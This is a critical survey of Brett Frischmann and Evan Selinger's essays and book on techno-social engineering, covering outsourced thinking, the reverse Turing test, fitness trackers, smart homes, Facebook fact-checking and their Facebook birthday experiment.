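# Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's Essays on Smart Technology and Outsourced Thinking

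## The authors, their essays and the ideas behind them

Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, are American academics who write about what digital technology does to human thought and behaviour. Between 2015 and 2018 they wrote short essays together for newspapers, magazines and a university blog. They develop the same ideas at length in their book *Re-Engineering Humanity*, which Cambridge University Press published in April 2018. In it, they argue that people who live among devices and services built to save them effort risk becoming predictable and, worse, programmable. They worry less about clever machines than about what Frischmann, speaking to the opinion site UnHerd, called "the engineering of unintelligent humans".

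Frischmann came to the subject from the study of shared resources. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned degrees in astrophysics and earth resources engineering before one in law, and in 2012 he published *Infrastructure*, a book on the social value of resources that many people share. He taught at Cardozo Law School in New York from 2010 to 2017, then moved to Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Selinger teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology and has written widely on technology and ethics, privacy and expertise.

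One of the book's main ideas seems to have started with Selinger and another with Frischmann. In a 2012 Huffington Post column, Selinger asked whether outsourcing morality to technology would diminish our humanity. In September 2014, Frischmann circulated a paper on applying the Turing test, a test of machine intelligence, to human beings. The book's first title was *Being Human in the 21st Century*. Frischmann lectured under that title in Turin in June 2015 and was presenting chapters to law faculties by February 2016.

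Frischmann and Selinger still write together. When New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invited comments on its proposed rule on the *Cancellation of Subscriptions* (2026), they submitted a joint comment with two other academics, Sarah Rajtmajer and Moshe Vardi, and attached an excerpt from the book.

### Who wrote which essay

The table follows the list in Frischmann's curriculum vitae. It leaves out his academic articles and a few columns that he wrote alone.

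| Date | Title | Outlet | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2015 | Will the internet of things result in predictable people? | The Guardian | Frischmann and Selinger |
| 10 December 2016 | Why it's dangerous to outsource our critical thinking to computers | The Guardian | Frischmann and Selinger |
| 26 June 2017 | Why you should care about net neutrality | Wired UK | Frischmann and Selinger |
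| 25 September 2017 | Robots have already taken over our work, but they're made of flesh ... | The Guardian | Frischmann and Selinger |
| 2017 | Why the FCC Should Prevent ISPs From Micromanaging our Lives | Blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society | Frischmann and Selinger |
| 23 March 2018 | How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death ... | Motherboard | Frischmann and Selinger |
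| 10 April 2018 | Here's why tech companies abuse our data: because we let them | The Guardian | Frischmann |
| 2018 | Deprogramming Students and Teachers | Blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society | Frischmann and Selinger |
| 2018 to 2019 | Nine posts | Scientific American blog network | Frischmann, alone or with co-authors other than Selinger |

Frischmann wrote the Scientific American series without Selinger. The magazine lists the nine posts under Frischmann's name, and the curriculum vitae credits Katherine Haenschen as co-author of the June 2018 post on Facebook. Readers can easily mistake the posts for joint work with Selinger because they draw on the two men's book, and Frischmann sometimes writes "we" when he refers to it.

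Frischmann and Selinger say in their acknowledgments that the book borrows directly from the Guardian essays of 2015 and 2016 and from the Wired UK essay. They also name a joint piece missing from the curriculum vitae, "The Danger of Smart Communication Technology", which the online magazine Arc published in September 2016. The early essays were therefore partly drafts of the book, but Frischmann wrote the Scientific American posts after it was published.

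### Techno-social engineering

Techno-social engineering is the central term of both the book and the essays. Frischmann and Selinger use it for any process in which technologies and social forces together affect how people think, perceive and act. They considered milder verbs, such as "influence" and "shape", but chose "engineer" because engineers design tools to reach a chosen end, and because the word suggests a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people who live in it.

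The "like" button is an everyday example. A user opens a social media app meaning to argue a point properly or tell a friend something personal, but clicks "like" or "retweet" instead because the button is right there and a considered reply takes work. Frischmann and Selinger add that the companies design their platforms to produce this style of communication because they profit from it. Nobody forces the user to click, but over thousands of repetitions the design affects how that person talks to friends.

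Frischmann and Selinger call techno-social engineering a constant in human history and do not treat it as bad in itself. In an October 2018 interview with The Economist, *Is technology re-engineering humanity?*, Frischmann said that civilisations have been re-engineering humanity for millennia. He and Selinger see the scale as new, now that companies and governments are putting networked sensors into homes, streets, clothing and bodies.

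The definition is broad, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Schools, clocks and written language all engineer people in this sense, so calling something techno-social engineering is not in itself a criticism. The authors need another way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

### Outsourcing

People also engineer themselves, and here the authors speak of outsourcing. Frischmann and Selinger define it as delegating physical, cognitive, emotional or ethical labour to a third party, often through a device or an app. They grant that rational people outsource for good reasons, chiefly to save time. But they list six things that tend to come with it:

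- passivity, as the person becomes more of a spectator
- decreased agency, since the person does less of the task and controls less of it
- decreased responsibility, which means less blame for failure and also less right to be proud of success
- increased ignorance of how the task gets done
- detachment from the experience
- decreased independence, which can end in the loss of the skill

A driver who follows spoken directions from satellite navigation arrives with less effort but may learn nothing about the route. Frischmann and Selinger extend this familiar example with an experiment by Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover. Pfeiffer attached electrodes to students walking through a park and stimulated the sartorius, a thigh muscle, to turn them left or right. He hoped to free walkers from staring at maps on their phones, but most of his volunteers told him that, once relieved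 of navigating, they wanted to check email as they walked.

The authors take this as a warning that designers do not control how people use the attention a device frees up, and that employers will soon expect employees to spend it on work. The remark about email is an anecdote Pfeiffer told Wired, so it can illustrate the point but hardly prove it.

Frischmann and Selinger do not think that every tool diminishes its user. A blind person skilled with a cane feels it as part of the body, and a practised driver feels much the same about a car. Such tools enlarge what the person can do. The list of six is best read as a set of questions to ask before handing something over. It does not measure anything, and some of its items overlap. Passivity and decreased agency, for example, are nearly the same complaint.

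### The reverse Turing test

The authors adapt an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing to separate harmful engineering from the ordinary kind. Turing wanted to avoid defining thinking when asking whether machines can think. In his test, an interrogator sends typed questions to a person and a machine in other rooms. If the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which, there is reason to call the machine intelligent.

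Frischmann and Selinger keep the set-up of the Turing test but observe the person instead of the machine. They ask whether an environment can make people indistinguishable from simple machines to an observer. In a later chapter, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), they describe simple machines as programmed and fully predictable. In their book, they call the procedure the "techno-social engineering test". Frischmann used the catchier "reverse Turing test" in a January 2018 lecture and a Salon column that March.

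Frischmann and Selinger take their everyday example from a May 2014 New York Times article, whose writer phoned an American Express call centre and became convinced that the voice belonged to a computer. The writer rang back, asked the agent, and accepted that the agent was human only on learning that the call centre was in India. American Express later confirmed it. The article's explanation was that the agent spoke English as a second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect instead that call centres script their staff so tightly that a person doing the job well sounds like a machine. Their suspicion is plausible, but the story doesn't show which explanation is right.

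The test has two steps. The investigator first runs an experiment, real or imagined, to see whether people in some setting behave like simple machines. The authors compare a positive result to a yellow traffic light, a signal to slow down and look closer. The investigator then judges whether the people have lost anything that matters, and the light turns red if they have or green if they haven't.

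The authors' example of mental arithmetic shows why a separate judgment is needed. Somebody who could multiply large numbers quickly and without error for ten minutes would look like a machine without being any worse off. In a similar but real case, judges at a Loebner competition, an annual event that stages Turing tests, three times mistook a woman named Cynthia Clay for a computer. At least one did so because she knew more about Shakespeare than the judge thought any human could. She was certainly thinking, and the judge had underestimated how much a person could know.

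Frischmann and Selinger expect tests of common sense and rationality to reveal more, since both bear on what it means to be human. In the rationality test, the machine always makes the choice that best serves its goals, whereas people are swayed by context and bias. A policy that helped people choose more consistently would therefore make them more like the machine. The authors recognise this and ask whether such a policy would dehumanise people. Many economists would answer that making fewer mistakes is simply an improvement. The traffic light does not settle that dispute, because choosing between red and green depends on what one already values in human beings.

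### Why "supposedly smart"

Frischmann argues in a 2018 Scientific American post, *The Misleading Power of Internet Metaphors*, that words can also do some of this engineering. He concedes that all metaphors leave something out, but says the technology industry's metaphors tend to leave out what is most important.

Frischmann's clearest example is the word "cloud". Early diagrams of the internet showed two users, their local service providers and a cloud in between, which stood for network connections that most people had no need to understand. Companies now sell cloud storage and cloud computing under the same image. He suggests replacing "cloud" with "on someone else's computer". A customer who stores family photographs on someone else's computer will naturally ask who owns it, which country it is in and who can access it.

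He treats "free" the same way. A service that charges no money may still take data in exchange, and possibly attention, labour and trust.

Frischmann objects to the word "smart" because it is flattering and covers very different things. A smart toaster and a smart car share little beyond some use of data and computing power, and a buyer who hears "smart" may not ask what the product does, who controls it or who gains from it. The word also makes the alternative sound stupid, though Frischmann points out that cash is a "dumb" technology and a very useful one. His remedy is to put "supposedly" in front of "smart" every time. He adopted the habit late. In the book, he and Selinger mostly write "smart" without the qualifier, while "supposedly smart" recurs in their 2020 chapter.

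This is good practical advice, and the substitution for "cloud" is especially easy to make and improves the conversation. But Frischmann and Selinger also rely on metaphors. They write of cogs and of people herding themselves like sheep, and Frischmann told The Economist that the public resembles frogs in slowly warming water. "Programmed" is also a metaphor when applied to people. It leaves out how people ignore, misuse or abandon the devices they buy, and readers can fairly ask the same thing about it that Frischmann asks about "smart".

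### The book and its public

*Re-Engineering Humanity* reached readers well outside law and philosophy departments. Nicholas Carr, a technology writer known for criticising automation, contributed the *Foreword* (2018), in which he stresses that people already let algorithms choose their films, their news and even their dates. He promises "a reasoned and judicious argument, not an alarmist screed". Carr is hardly neutral, since Frischmann and Selinger cite his warnings about navigation devices in support of their own. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, was less enthusiastic. His endorsement on the publisher's page for the book calls its perspective pragmatic "if somewhat dystopic".

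The Economist asked Frischmann five questions for its Open Future series and published his answers with an excerpt from the book. Frischmann also says that the Guardian chose it as one of the best books of 2018, and that he spoke about it at Harvard, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Chatham House between November 2018 and April 2019. This attention shows interest in the book but is little evidence that its thesis is true.

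### What the book can argue that an essay cannot

A newspaper essay can warn against a single device or policy, but most of the steps that worry Frischmann and Selinger look harmless one at a time. The obvious reply to any such warning is that the gadget is useful and nobody has to buy it. Their book has room for an argument about the combined effect of these steps.

Frischmann and Selinger base their argument on the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of an extra sheep but shares the loss of grass with the others, so each keeps adding sheep until the pasture is ruined. The authors think decisions about technology can add up in the same way, and they call the result "humanity's techno-social dilemma". They don't blame only companies, since people also choose the devices and put them on their children.

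Selinger argues that as people get used to each new practice, they accept the next proposal more easily. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, published as *Re engineering Humanity*, he gave the example of the American driver's licence, which began as permission to drive, became proof of age for buying alcohol, and now, in a stricter form, is used to board aeroplanes. When Selinger explained the new licence to his father-in-law, his father-in-law suggested putting microchips in citizens, and thought it would be easy because phones already track everyone. Selinger expects that many people would resist.

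The comparison with the pasture is weaker in one respect, because it is harder to see what people are using up when they buy a voice assistant than to see that the grass has gone. In the 2020 chapter, Frischmann and Selinger answer that humanity itself is a shared resource, a set of ideals and capabilities that each generation inherits and owes to the next. That is a serious answer, though nobody knows how to measure such a resource.

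The book also includes a long thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would plug themselves into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, and thought they should refuse. Frischmann and Selinger's version, "Experience Machine n.0", is a whole world of connected sensors and automated systems that aims to give everyone the most happiness at the least cost. Because effort counts as a cost, the system would take over finding one's way, making decisions, learning and getting along with others. It would also shape people's tastes, since the cheapest way to satisfy them would be to lower what they want. Individuals would not choose whether to plug in, so the question becomes whether to build such a world for everybody, including people not yet born.

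Frischmann and Selinger say that the machine is a metaphor and that they do not expect anyone to build it. They think most people would decline to build it, but the philosopher Peter Singer told them that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. They reply that people disagree about what a good life is, and that a decent world must leave room for different answers. From this they derive two freedoms. The "freedom to be off" is the practical ability to live, at least at times, outside connected and monitored systems. "Freedom from engineered determinism" protects a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and wishes.

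Frischmann and Selinger argue that even a majority in favour of the machine would not justify it, because people's preferences depend on the environment that formed them. This is the most contestable step in their argument, since it lets them discount anyone who is content with modern technology on the ground that technology produced the contentment. They admit that the same is true of those who resist, whose values earlier generations engineered. If so, the origin of a preference cannot determine whether it deserves respect, and they have to make their case by showing what particular devices do to their users.

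## Connected devices, smart homes and fitness trackers

Frischmann and Selinger first presented their argument about connected devices to general readers in *Will the internet of things result in predictable people?*, which the Guardian published on 10 August 2015. "Internet of things" is the industry's name for everyday objects with sensors and network connections. Promoters said they would reduce waste and bring people what they want more cheaply. Critics worried about privacy, security and dependence on one company's products. Frischmann and Selinger thought both sides had neglected the more basic question of what happens to people who can no longer, in practice, go offline.

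### The argument of 2015

Frischmann and Selinger start with seamless devices, which anticipate their owners' wishes and so reduce transaction costs, meaning the time, effort and attention that decisions take. To do this, the devices need a steady supply of data about their owners, and so, they write, "the leash connecting us to the internet needs to tighten". They say the usual reply, that unhappy users can switch off, was already unconvincing in 2015, because bosses and friends expected people to be reachable. Silencing notifications or keeping a weekly day without screens gives some relief but doesn't change other people's expectations.

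Frischmann and Selinger think people lose what the Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen calls "breathing room", time away from observation, judgment and other people's plans, in which a person can experiment and develop. People find it at home, on hiking trails and in small gaps such as the walk home from the train. Phones already interrupt these gaps, and sensors everywhere would leave fewer of them.

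Frischmann and Selinger take their example from David Rose, who wrote *Enchanted Objects*. Rose looked forward to kitchen walls that would display family members' moods in lines of coloured light, so that nobody would have to pester a spouse or child with questions. Frischmann and Selinger find it ironic that a home designed to spare people conversation would also end their freedom to be off. The example is well chosen, because the wall would take away the little breathing room a teenager gets by muttering "fine" at dinner.

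Finally, the essay argues that the more companies know about a person and that person's neighbours, the better they can predict both, and the more ways they have to influence what people believe and want. It therefore closes with the reverse Turing test.

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow objected to devices that gather everything they can about a person, guess what that person wants and then send alerts. He proposed instead a local "device ecosystem" whose users would share information only voluntarily and for their own benefit. Frischmann and Selinger call this a partial fix because companies can engineer people's willingness to share. They say Facebook set out to change what people were prepared to share and succeeded.

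Their objection is fair, but it gives Doctorow too little credit. A local system would at least stop companies from collecting data by default. In their book, Frischmann and Selinger describe a coffee maker on a timer, a thermostat that senses whether anyone is home and a light switch that detects motion, none of which needs a connection beyond the house. This suggests that the tightening leash is often a business decision, and a different design could loosen it.

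### Personalised messages, uniform behaviour

*How Personalization Leads to Homogeneity* (2018), one of the Scientific American posts, argues that personalised services make people more alike. Frischmann wrote it with Deven Desai, who teaches at Georgia Tech's business school. Suppose a charity wants each supporter to give $100 after a disaster. In a longer version of the essay, *The Promise and Peril of Personalization*, Frischmann and Desai imagine that one supporter cares most about public health and another is moved by the thought of people starving. The charity sends each a different appeal, chosen to suit them, and both give $100.

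Advertisers do the same thing to get clicks. Facebook shows each user a different feed, but it wants them all to scroll, click, post, like and share. These actions, which the company calls "engagement", produce data and revenue.

The longer essay also offers a good test of personalisation, which is whom it serves. A tailor takes a customer's measurements to make a suit that fits. A shop that uses personal data to charge each buyer as much as that buyer will pay serves itself. The charity serves disaster victims. Commercial websites are harder to judge, since the same data may bring a reader useful local news and also go to advertisers under agreements the reader never sees.

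The uniformity, however, depends partly on what one counts as the same action. If two people donate to a charity for different reasons, their actions may be the same only in the charity's accounts. A Facebook "post" can be a birth announcement or a political rant. Frischmann and Desai concede that people do not always perform the same action, and that repeated engagement does not necessarily change anyone's beliefs. They also tell readers to abandon blind faith that personalisation works. That is sensible advice, but personalisation can make people uniform only to the extent that it works.

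### Fitness trackers in schools

The book's first chapter is about fitness trackers, though none of the joint essays in the table above deals mainly with them. Selinger wrote alone about self-tracking for the Los Angeles Review of Books in February 2015. The chapter begins with Oral Roberts University, a Christian college in Oklahoma, which drew national attention in 2016 for making new students wear a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps and records heart rate. According to *This university is making all of its freshmen wear FitBits* in The Week, 900 freshmen had to average 10,000 steps a day and 150 minutes of intense activity a week. The results could count for up to a fifth of the physical education grade.

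The uproar was partly misplaced. Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out in *The Case for Precise Outrage* that the university already required students to track their activity. Students had previously kept a fitness journal, Fortune (2016) reported, and Higher Ed Dive noted that the old system relied on trust and that students could opt out of the new one. Frischmann and Selinger accept all this but are interested in what was lost when the new system replaced the journal.

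A student who keeps an exercise journal has to remember what she did, decide what counts and choose how to present it. After a 21-minute run she can write 21, round down to 20 or claim 25. Frischmann and Selinger know that this tempts students to cheat, but they think that deciding how to represent oneself to others is part of learning to live with them. This is an odd defense of journals in a graded course, where an honest student may lose marks to one who exaggerates. Their practical suggestion is better: students could wear a fitness tracker and also write about what its figures show and leave out.

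In the book, one of the two authors, without saying which, recalls his first-grader coming home delighted to have won a watch. Frischmann (2016) tells the story as his own in a law article, *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*. His school district had a $1.5 million grant and wanted randomly selected pupils to wear activity watches for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. The letter home did not mention opting out. Frischmann kept his son out of the programme and complained to the superintendent about "child surveillance", a phrase nobody had used until then. People became uneasy, but they treated the problem as one of disclosure and consent, and very little changed.

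Frischmann was more worried that children who wear the watch without question may grow up readier to accept monitoring by employers and insurers. He and Selinger use the term "surveillance creep" for the wider pattern in which monitoring spreads to new settings, collects new kinds of data or serves new purposes, while the people being watched get used to it. They imagine a school board that, after a few successful years of activity watches, proposes sensors to measure pupils' attention, and later a full map of each child's brain activity for tailoring lessons. Each step would prepare people for the next, as with the driver's licence.

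The economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise "nudges", calls slippery-slope reasoning "slope-mongering" and wants people to judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery-slope argument is respectable if it includes a plausible mechanism for each step and a reason why that mechanism deserves attention. In their example, drivers accepted satellite navigation because it was useful, and this made location tracking on phones seem normal. An app that shows friends where you are would probably have met more resistance if it had come first.

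The navigation story is a plausible guess about a history that did not happen. The authors acknowledge that the effect of college Fitbits on students' acceptance of surveillance "requires empirical testing". In the law article, Frischmann says the same of a related claim, that the habit of clicking "I agree" follows people from one device to another. His only evidence for it was anecdotes and informal surveys of students and audiences. He also notes in a footnote that many young people care about privacy and manage their Facebook settings, which is some evidence to the contrary.

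### What trackers do to the people who wear them

The evidence on exercise is much better. In *Effectiveness of Wearable Activity Trackers to Increase Physical Activity and Improve Health*, Ty Ferguson and colleagues (2022) summarised 39 systematic reviews covering about 164,000 people and found that trackers added roughly 1,800 steps a day and reduced weight by about one kilogram. The extra walking is worthwhile, and any school considering giving up trackers would have to take its loss into account.

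Individual trials are less favourable to wearable devices. John Jakicic and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention on Long-term Weight Loss*, followed 471 young adults on a weight-loss programme for two years. Those who used a wearable device lost 3.5 kilograms on average, while those who recorded their own activity on a website lost 5.9. This result seems to support Frischmann and Selinger's view, although the trial did not exactly compare a journal with a Fitbit.

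Eric Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Activity Trackers With and Without Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, randomly assigned 800 employees in Singapore to a control group, a Fitbit alone, or a Fitbit with rewards paid either in cash or to charity. After six months, the cash group did 29 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week than the control group. Six months after the payments stopped, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between the two groups, and only about a tenth of the participants were still wearing the device.

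Measuring an activity may also make it less enjoyable. Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, reported six experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016). In one, 105 students coloured in shapes, and those who saw a running count coloured more but enjoyed it less. In another, with 95 participants, people who could check a pedometer walked more but enjoyed walking less. Etkin argues that counting makes a pastime feel like work. The experiments were short, and people who already dislike exercise have less enjoyment to lose.

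None of this research tests whether wearers become more tolerant of surveillance, but it does undercut the idea that the device trains its user, since so many users stop wearing it. Stopping is harder for students whose grades depend on the device and for employees whose insurance costs depend on it. The book reports that more than 70 large American companies had started programmes like the one at Oral Roberts. It cites the scholars Gordon Hull and Frank Pasquale, who argue that workplace wellness schemes have routinely failed to improve health or cut medical costs. Hull and Pasquale suspect that the schemes survive because they teach employees to see illness as a personal failing that costs the company money. This claim about motive is harder to establish than the disappointing results.

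### Smart homes

Frischmann and Selinger propose two default rules for household objects. Designers should not connect an object to a network, and should make it only as smart as its task requires. They allow exceptions for good reasons. A sensor that detects water in a basement is useless unless it can alert somebody, so it should communicate. It may even call a repair service directly, as long as the owner has actively chosen this.

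The rules are modest and would have prevented some real trouble. Samsung once warned buyers in its privacy terms that a television with voice control might capture personal conversations and send them to a third party. In 2017 Burger King broadcast an advertisement in which an actor asked Google about the Whopper. Google's home speakers picked up the question from the television and began reading out a Wikipedia entry that Burger King had allegedly edited. Companies other than the manufacturer could therefore activate a speaker in someone's home.

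Connected devices also have benefits that Frischmann and Selinger discuss only briefly. A voice-controlled light switch gives more independence to someone who cannot easily reach an ordinary one, much as Frischmann and Selinger say a cane helps a blind person. The Hastings Center's *Continuous Health Monitoring* describes researchers' hopes that wearable devices will detect illness early, perhaps even cancer, as well as worries about health surveillance. People in these situations may want a device because it is always on.

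The case that smart thermostats save energy is weaker than it looks. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Alec Brandon and colleagues (2022) report two field experiments that gave smart thermostats to randomly chosen households. Over 18 months, they found little evidence that the thermostats affected energy use, partly because residents overrode the efficient settings.

Homes in 2025 closely matched parts of the 2015 picture. That March, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some American owners of its Echo speakers keep voice recordings on the device. In October, a failure in Amazon's cloud service left some owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds unable to control the temperature, though warming a bed does not require a distant data centre. Other developments favour Doctorow. Matter, an industry standard introduced in 2022, lets products from different makers work together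 over a home's own network. Watches and rings now estimate their wearers' stress, but Rose's mood wall has not become common in kitchens.

### From prediction to control

The Guardian essay's weakest step is its quick move from saying that people are predictable to saying that they are programmable. Knowing that a commuter will catch the 7.40 train does not give anyone the power to put her on a bus. People with fixed habits may even be the hardest to influence. To control someone, a company must be able to change something that the person responds to, such as a price or a default setting. Frischmann and Desai come close to this point when they say that information about a person must be "actionable" to be useful.

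The law article discusses an experiment that shows how wide the gap can be. Researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reduced the number of emotionally positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users. The users' own posts shifted in the same direction, by as little as a thousandth of a standard deviation. The researchers argued that in early 2013 even this would have affected hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Such a small effect is useless for controlling any particular person, though it may matter across a population. The experiment did not tailor posts to individuals, so a personalised version might have a larger effect.

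Institutions can also steer people without predicting their behavior. Oral Roberts University got its students walking by counting their steps toward their grade, which required no forecast of their habits. Prediction makes influence easier by showing whom to approach and when, but whoever sets the rules has most of the power. Frischmann and Selinger's argument would be stronger if it started with the power to set rules.

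In *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between* (2018), written for Motherboard after a self-driving Uber killed someone, Frischmann and Selinger imagine propane tanks falling from a truck towards an autonomous car. They list seven ways to program its response, from sacrificing the passenger to saving whoever has paid most for a new kind of insurance. They insist that choosing among these depends on somebody's values, not calculation alone, and ask whether politicians, manufacturers, insurers or buyers should decide. Some engineers answer that such crashes will be too rare to justify delaying a technology that saves lives. Frischmann and Selinger find this reasonable but incomplete, because the same software will also distribute injuries, damage and delay. For example, a traffic system might let a woman on her way to a business meeting pass another who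 is going to her son's recital. This example is better than the propane tanks because it would recur every day and doesn't require a freak accident.

### The freedom to be off

Frischmann developed the idea of a freedom to be off in the 2016 law article. He stresses that people must actually be able to exercise this freedom, and calls it a constitutional matter in the broad sense that it concerns what sort of society people want to build, whatever a written constitution says. Radio and television reached into the home, but somebody had to switch them on. Frischmann grants that people in 2016 still regularly exercised the freedom to be off. He claims that they will lose it as sensors connect one setting to the next, but calls this claim "admittedly speculative".

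Two years later, after someone called him a Luddite, Frischmann defended the label in *There's Nothing Wrong with Being a Luddite*. He follows the political theorist Langdon Winner, who in 1977 recommended withdrawing from a technology to learn what it does to people. He also cites Michael Lachney and Taylor Dotson, who write that people who give up their devices for a while begin to notice, once the withdrawal passes, how much those devices had patterned their days. On this view, a break is a kind of experiment, and a society in which nobody can take one loses the ability to compare life with and without the technology.

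Frischmann says that deleting Facebook accounts "isn't a serious solution", though many people urged it in 2018 after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. People rely on Facebook to keep up with relatives, organise events and deal with colleagues, and somebody who leaves alone bears all the disadvantages of leaving. He expected perhaps a hundred thousand people to quit and the overwhelming majority not to, "because they cannot, at least not yet". He also distrusts the screen-time tools that Apple and Google had begun to offer, since a person who uses an app to limit phone use is still using the phone. He recommends enlisting friends and family, and wants companies to give up addictive design and surveillance-based business models.

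"Cannot" is too strong for many of these people, who could leave but have decided that they would lose too much. Frischmann admits that it is notoriously difficult to measure how far social pressure determines what people use. His argument is more convincing when someone else makes the decision. An adult can take off a Fitbit, as most of the Singapore employees did, but a first-grader depends on a parent who reads the letter from school and is willing to object.

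## Handing critical thinking to computers

*Why it's dangerous to outsource our critical thinking to computers*, Frischmann and Selinger's second Guardian essay, is about search results and news feeds, where people may hand over their judgment about what to believe. It appeared on 10 December 2016, a month after the American presidential election. Google had just removed some offensive autosuggestions. Until that week, it suggested "evil" to users who typed "jews are", then gave them links to antisemitic sites. Facebook was facing criticism over false news during the campaign. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had admitted the problem was structural, since the site financially rewarded sensational stories whether or not they were true.

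Facebook planned to develop algorithms to rate how trustworthy stories were. Frischmann and Selinger thought this could do lasting harm. They argued that because Facebook had so many users, its ratings would in effect train people to let a computer judge for them. They wanted the company to spend its money teaching users to spot problems themselves.

Frischmann and Selinger start with the time it takes to check a story. Sharing one takes a second, but finding out who wrote it and whether it is true may take ten minutes, and by then a dozen more have appeared in the feed. They also call judgment a "mental muscle", which weakens when people don't use it. On this view, a reader who relies on a rating becomes slightly worse at finding answers without one. This matters because democracies, they write, "require citizens to be capable of exerting thoughtful, independent judgment". Voters could be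 well informed and still lack that ability if they had accepted whatever a company's software approved.

The essay is not entirely consistent. Frischmann and Selinger complain that Facebook doesn't identify bad reporting or even separate false news from satire, but a site that did so would make some of its readers' judgments for them. Nobody can check everything, and newspaper readers have always relied on editors. A better objection is to giving this work to one very large company whose reasons readers cannot see. A label with an explanation and links to the evidence might even teach readers something.

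### What Facebook did next

Facebook relied on human judgment as well as algorithms. Five days after the essay appeared, it announced that it would send suspect stories to outside fact-checkers and mark the ones they rejected as disputed. In April 2017 it put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds, roughly the kind of teaching Frischmann and Selinger wanted. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020). People who read the tips got better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, although the benefit shrank within weeks.

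In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It replaced the checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate short corrections, and software publishes those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The first notes appeared that April. Meta also promised to bring political posts back into feeds and to focus its automatic filters on illegal material and serious violations. People who write and rate notes use their own judgment, but everyone else still reads conclusions that other people reached.

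### The birthday experiment

Frischmann has also tested Facebook's influence directly. He and Katherine Haenschen, then an assistant professor of communication at Virginia Tech, described the experiment in *How Facebook Programmed Our Relatives* on 21 June 2018. Frischmann regretted giving Facebook his birth date, so he changed it to a false one. When the false date came, his inbox filled with birthday greetings, including one from a close relative who had talked to him by phone on his real birthday.

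In the summer of 2017 Frischmann and Haenschen recruited 11 people to change their birthdays on Facebook to randomly assigned dates. The recruits had 10,042 friends between them, 10.7 per cent of whom wished them a happy birthday on the false date. Hardly anyone noticed the mistake. The rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rates in 2015 and 2016, when the dates were real. More than a quarter of the messages were just "HBD" or "Happy Birthday", without a name. Frischmann and Haenschen concluded that Facebook had programmed people to send good wishes whether or not the date was true.

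The experiment is good evidence that people rely on the notification rather than their memories, but relying on a notification is very different from being programmed. Nearly nine in ten friends did not send a greeting on Facebook, and those who did had good reason to believe the date, since it came from their friend's own profile. They would have made the same mistake if they had read a false date in a paper diary.

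Haenschen, Frischmann and Ellenbogen (2021) gave a fuller account in an academic journal. Friends who had closer ties to the recruits, or who had sent birthday wishes before, were more likely to respond, but neither predicted whether they would send a greeting or question the date. The false date tricked even people who knew the real birthday and kept track of it offline. This result is the best support for Frischmann's argument, because these people had the right answer and did not use it. But counting greetings and questions does not identify people who noticed the error and politely said nothing.

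The journalist David Plotz had already tried a cruder version for Slate, setting his Facebook birthday to 11, 25 and 28 July in turn. Digiday's *The Facebook Birthday Effect* reports that many of his friends congratulated him more than once. Trust in a friend's profile hardly explains the repeated greetings, though this was only one man's prank. Frischmann and Haenschen hoped to do more research, but a funder withdrew after the Cambridge Analytica scandal because it considered social media experiments too risky.

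### Who plans the route

Frischmann took up the question more broadly in *Is Smart Technology Making Us Dumb?*, a Scientific American post that he wrote alone. He first answers that it depends, since there are many types of intelligence and technology affects them differently. He then answers yes, saying that people may be making themselves dumber when they let supposedly smart products run their daily lives for convenience.

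When people tell him that their phones extend their minds, Frischmann asks who is doing what thinking. If a driver uses GPS, the software plans the route. Google or Waze learns about the driver, the surroundings and other people on the road, while the driver may learn very little. He suspects that such users are instead "extending the reach of others into their mind". He adds that the companies get smarter by recording how users react to what they read, not by reading it themselves.

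By the end of the post he is uncertain again. The internet delivered something like the library of Alexandria, but he can't tell whether using it has made people more capable, and he wonders whether the evidence is ambiguous or he isn't reflecting on it well enough. He also worries that people may be losing the abilities they need to judge what they gain and lose. In a radio interview, *Expert: Smart Tech Is Making Us Dumb*, he said plainly that smart technology is making people dumb, but the post's uncertain answer is more persuasive.

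In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. They might say that the driver's route planning takes place partly in the phone.

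Otto, however, wrote his notebook himself. A driver usually can't see why the software recommends one road over another, or whether a company gains from the choice. Frischmann's question is useful here because it distinguishes a notebook from a commercial service. But he conflates two complaints. What Google learns from a journey affects privacy and power, not the driver's ability to find the way. Google would learn nothing from a navigation device with no internet connection, but the device might do just as much damage to the driver's sense of direction.

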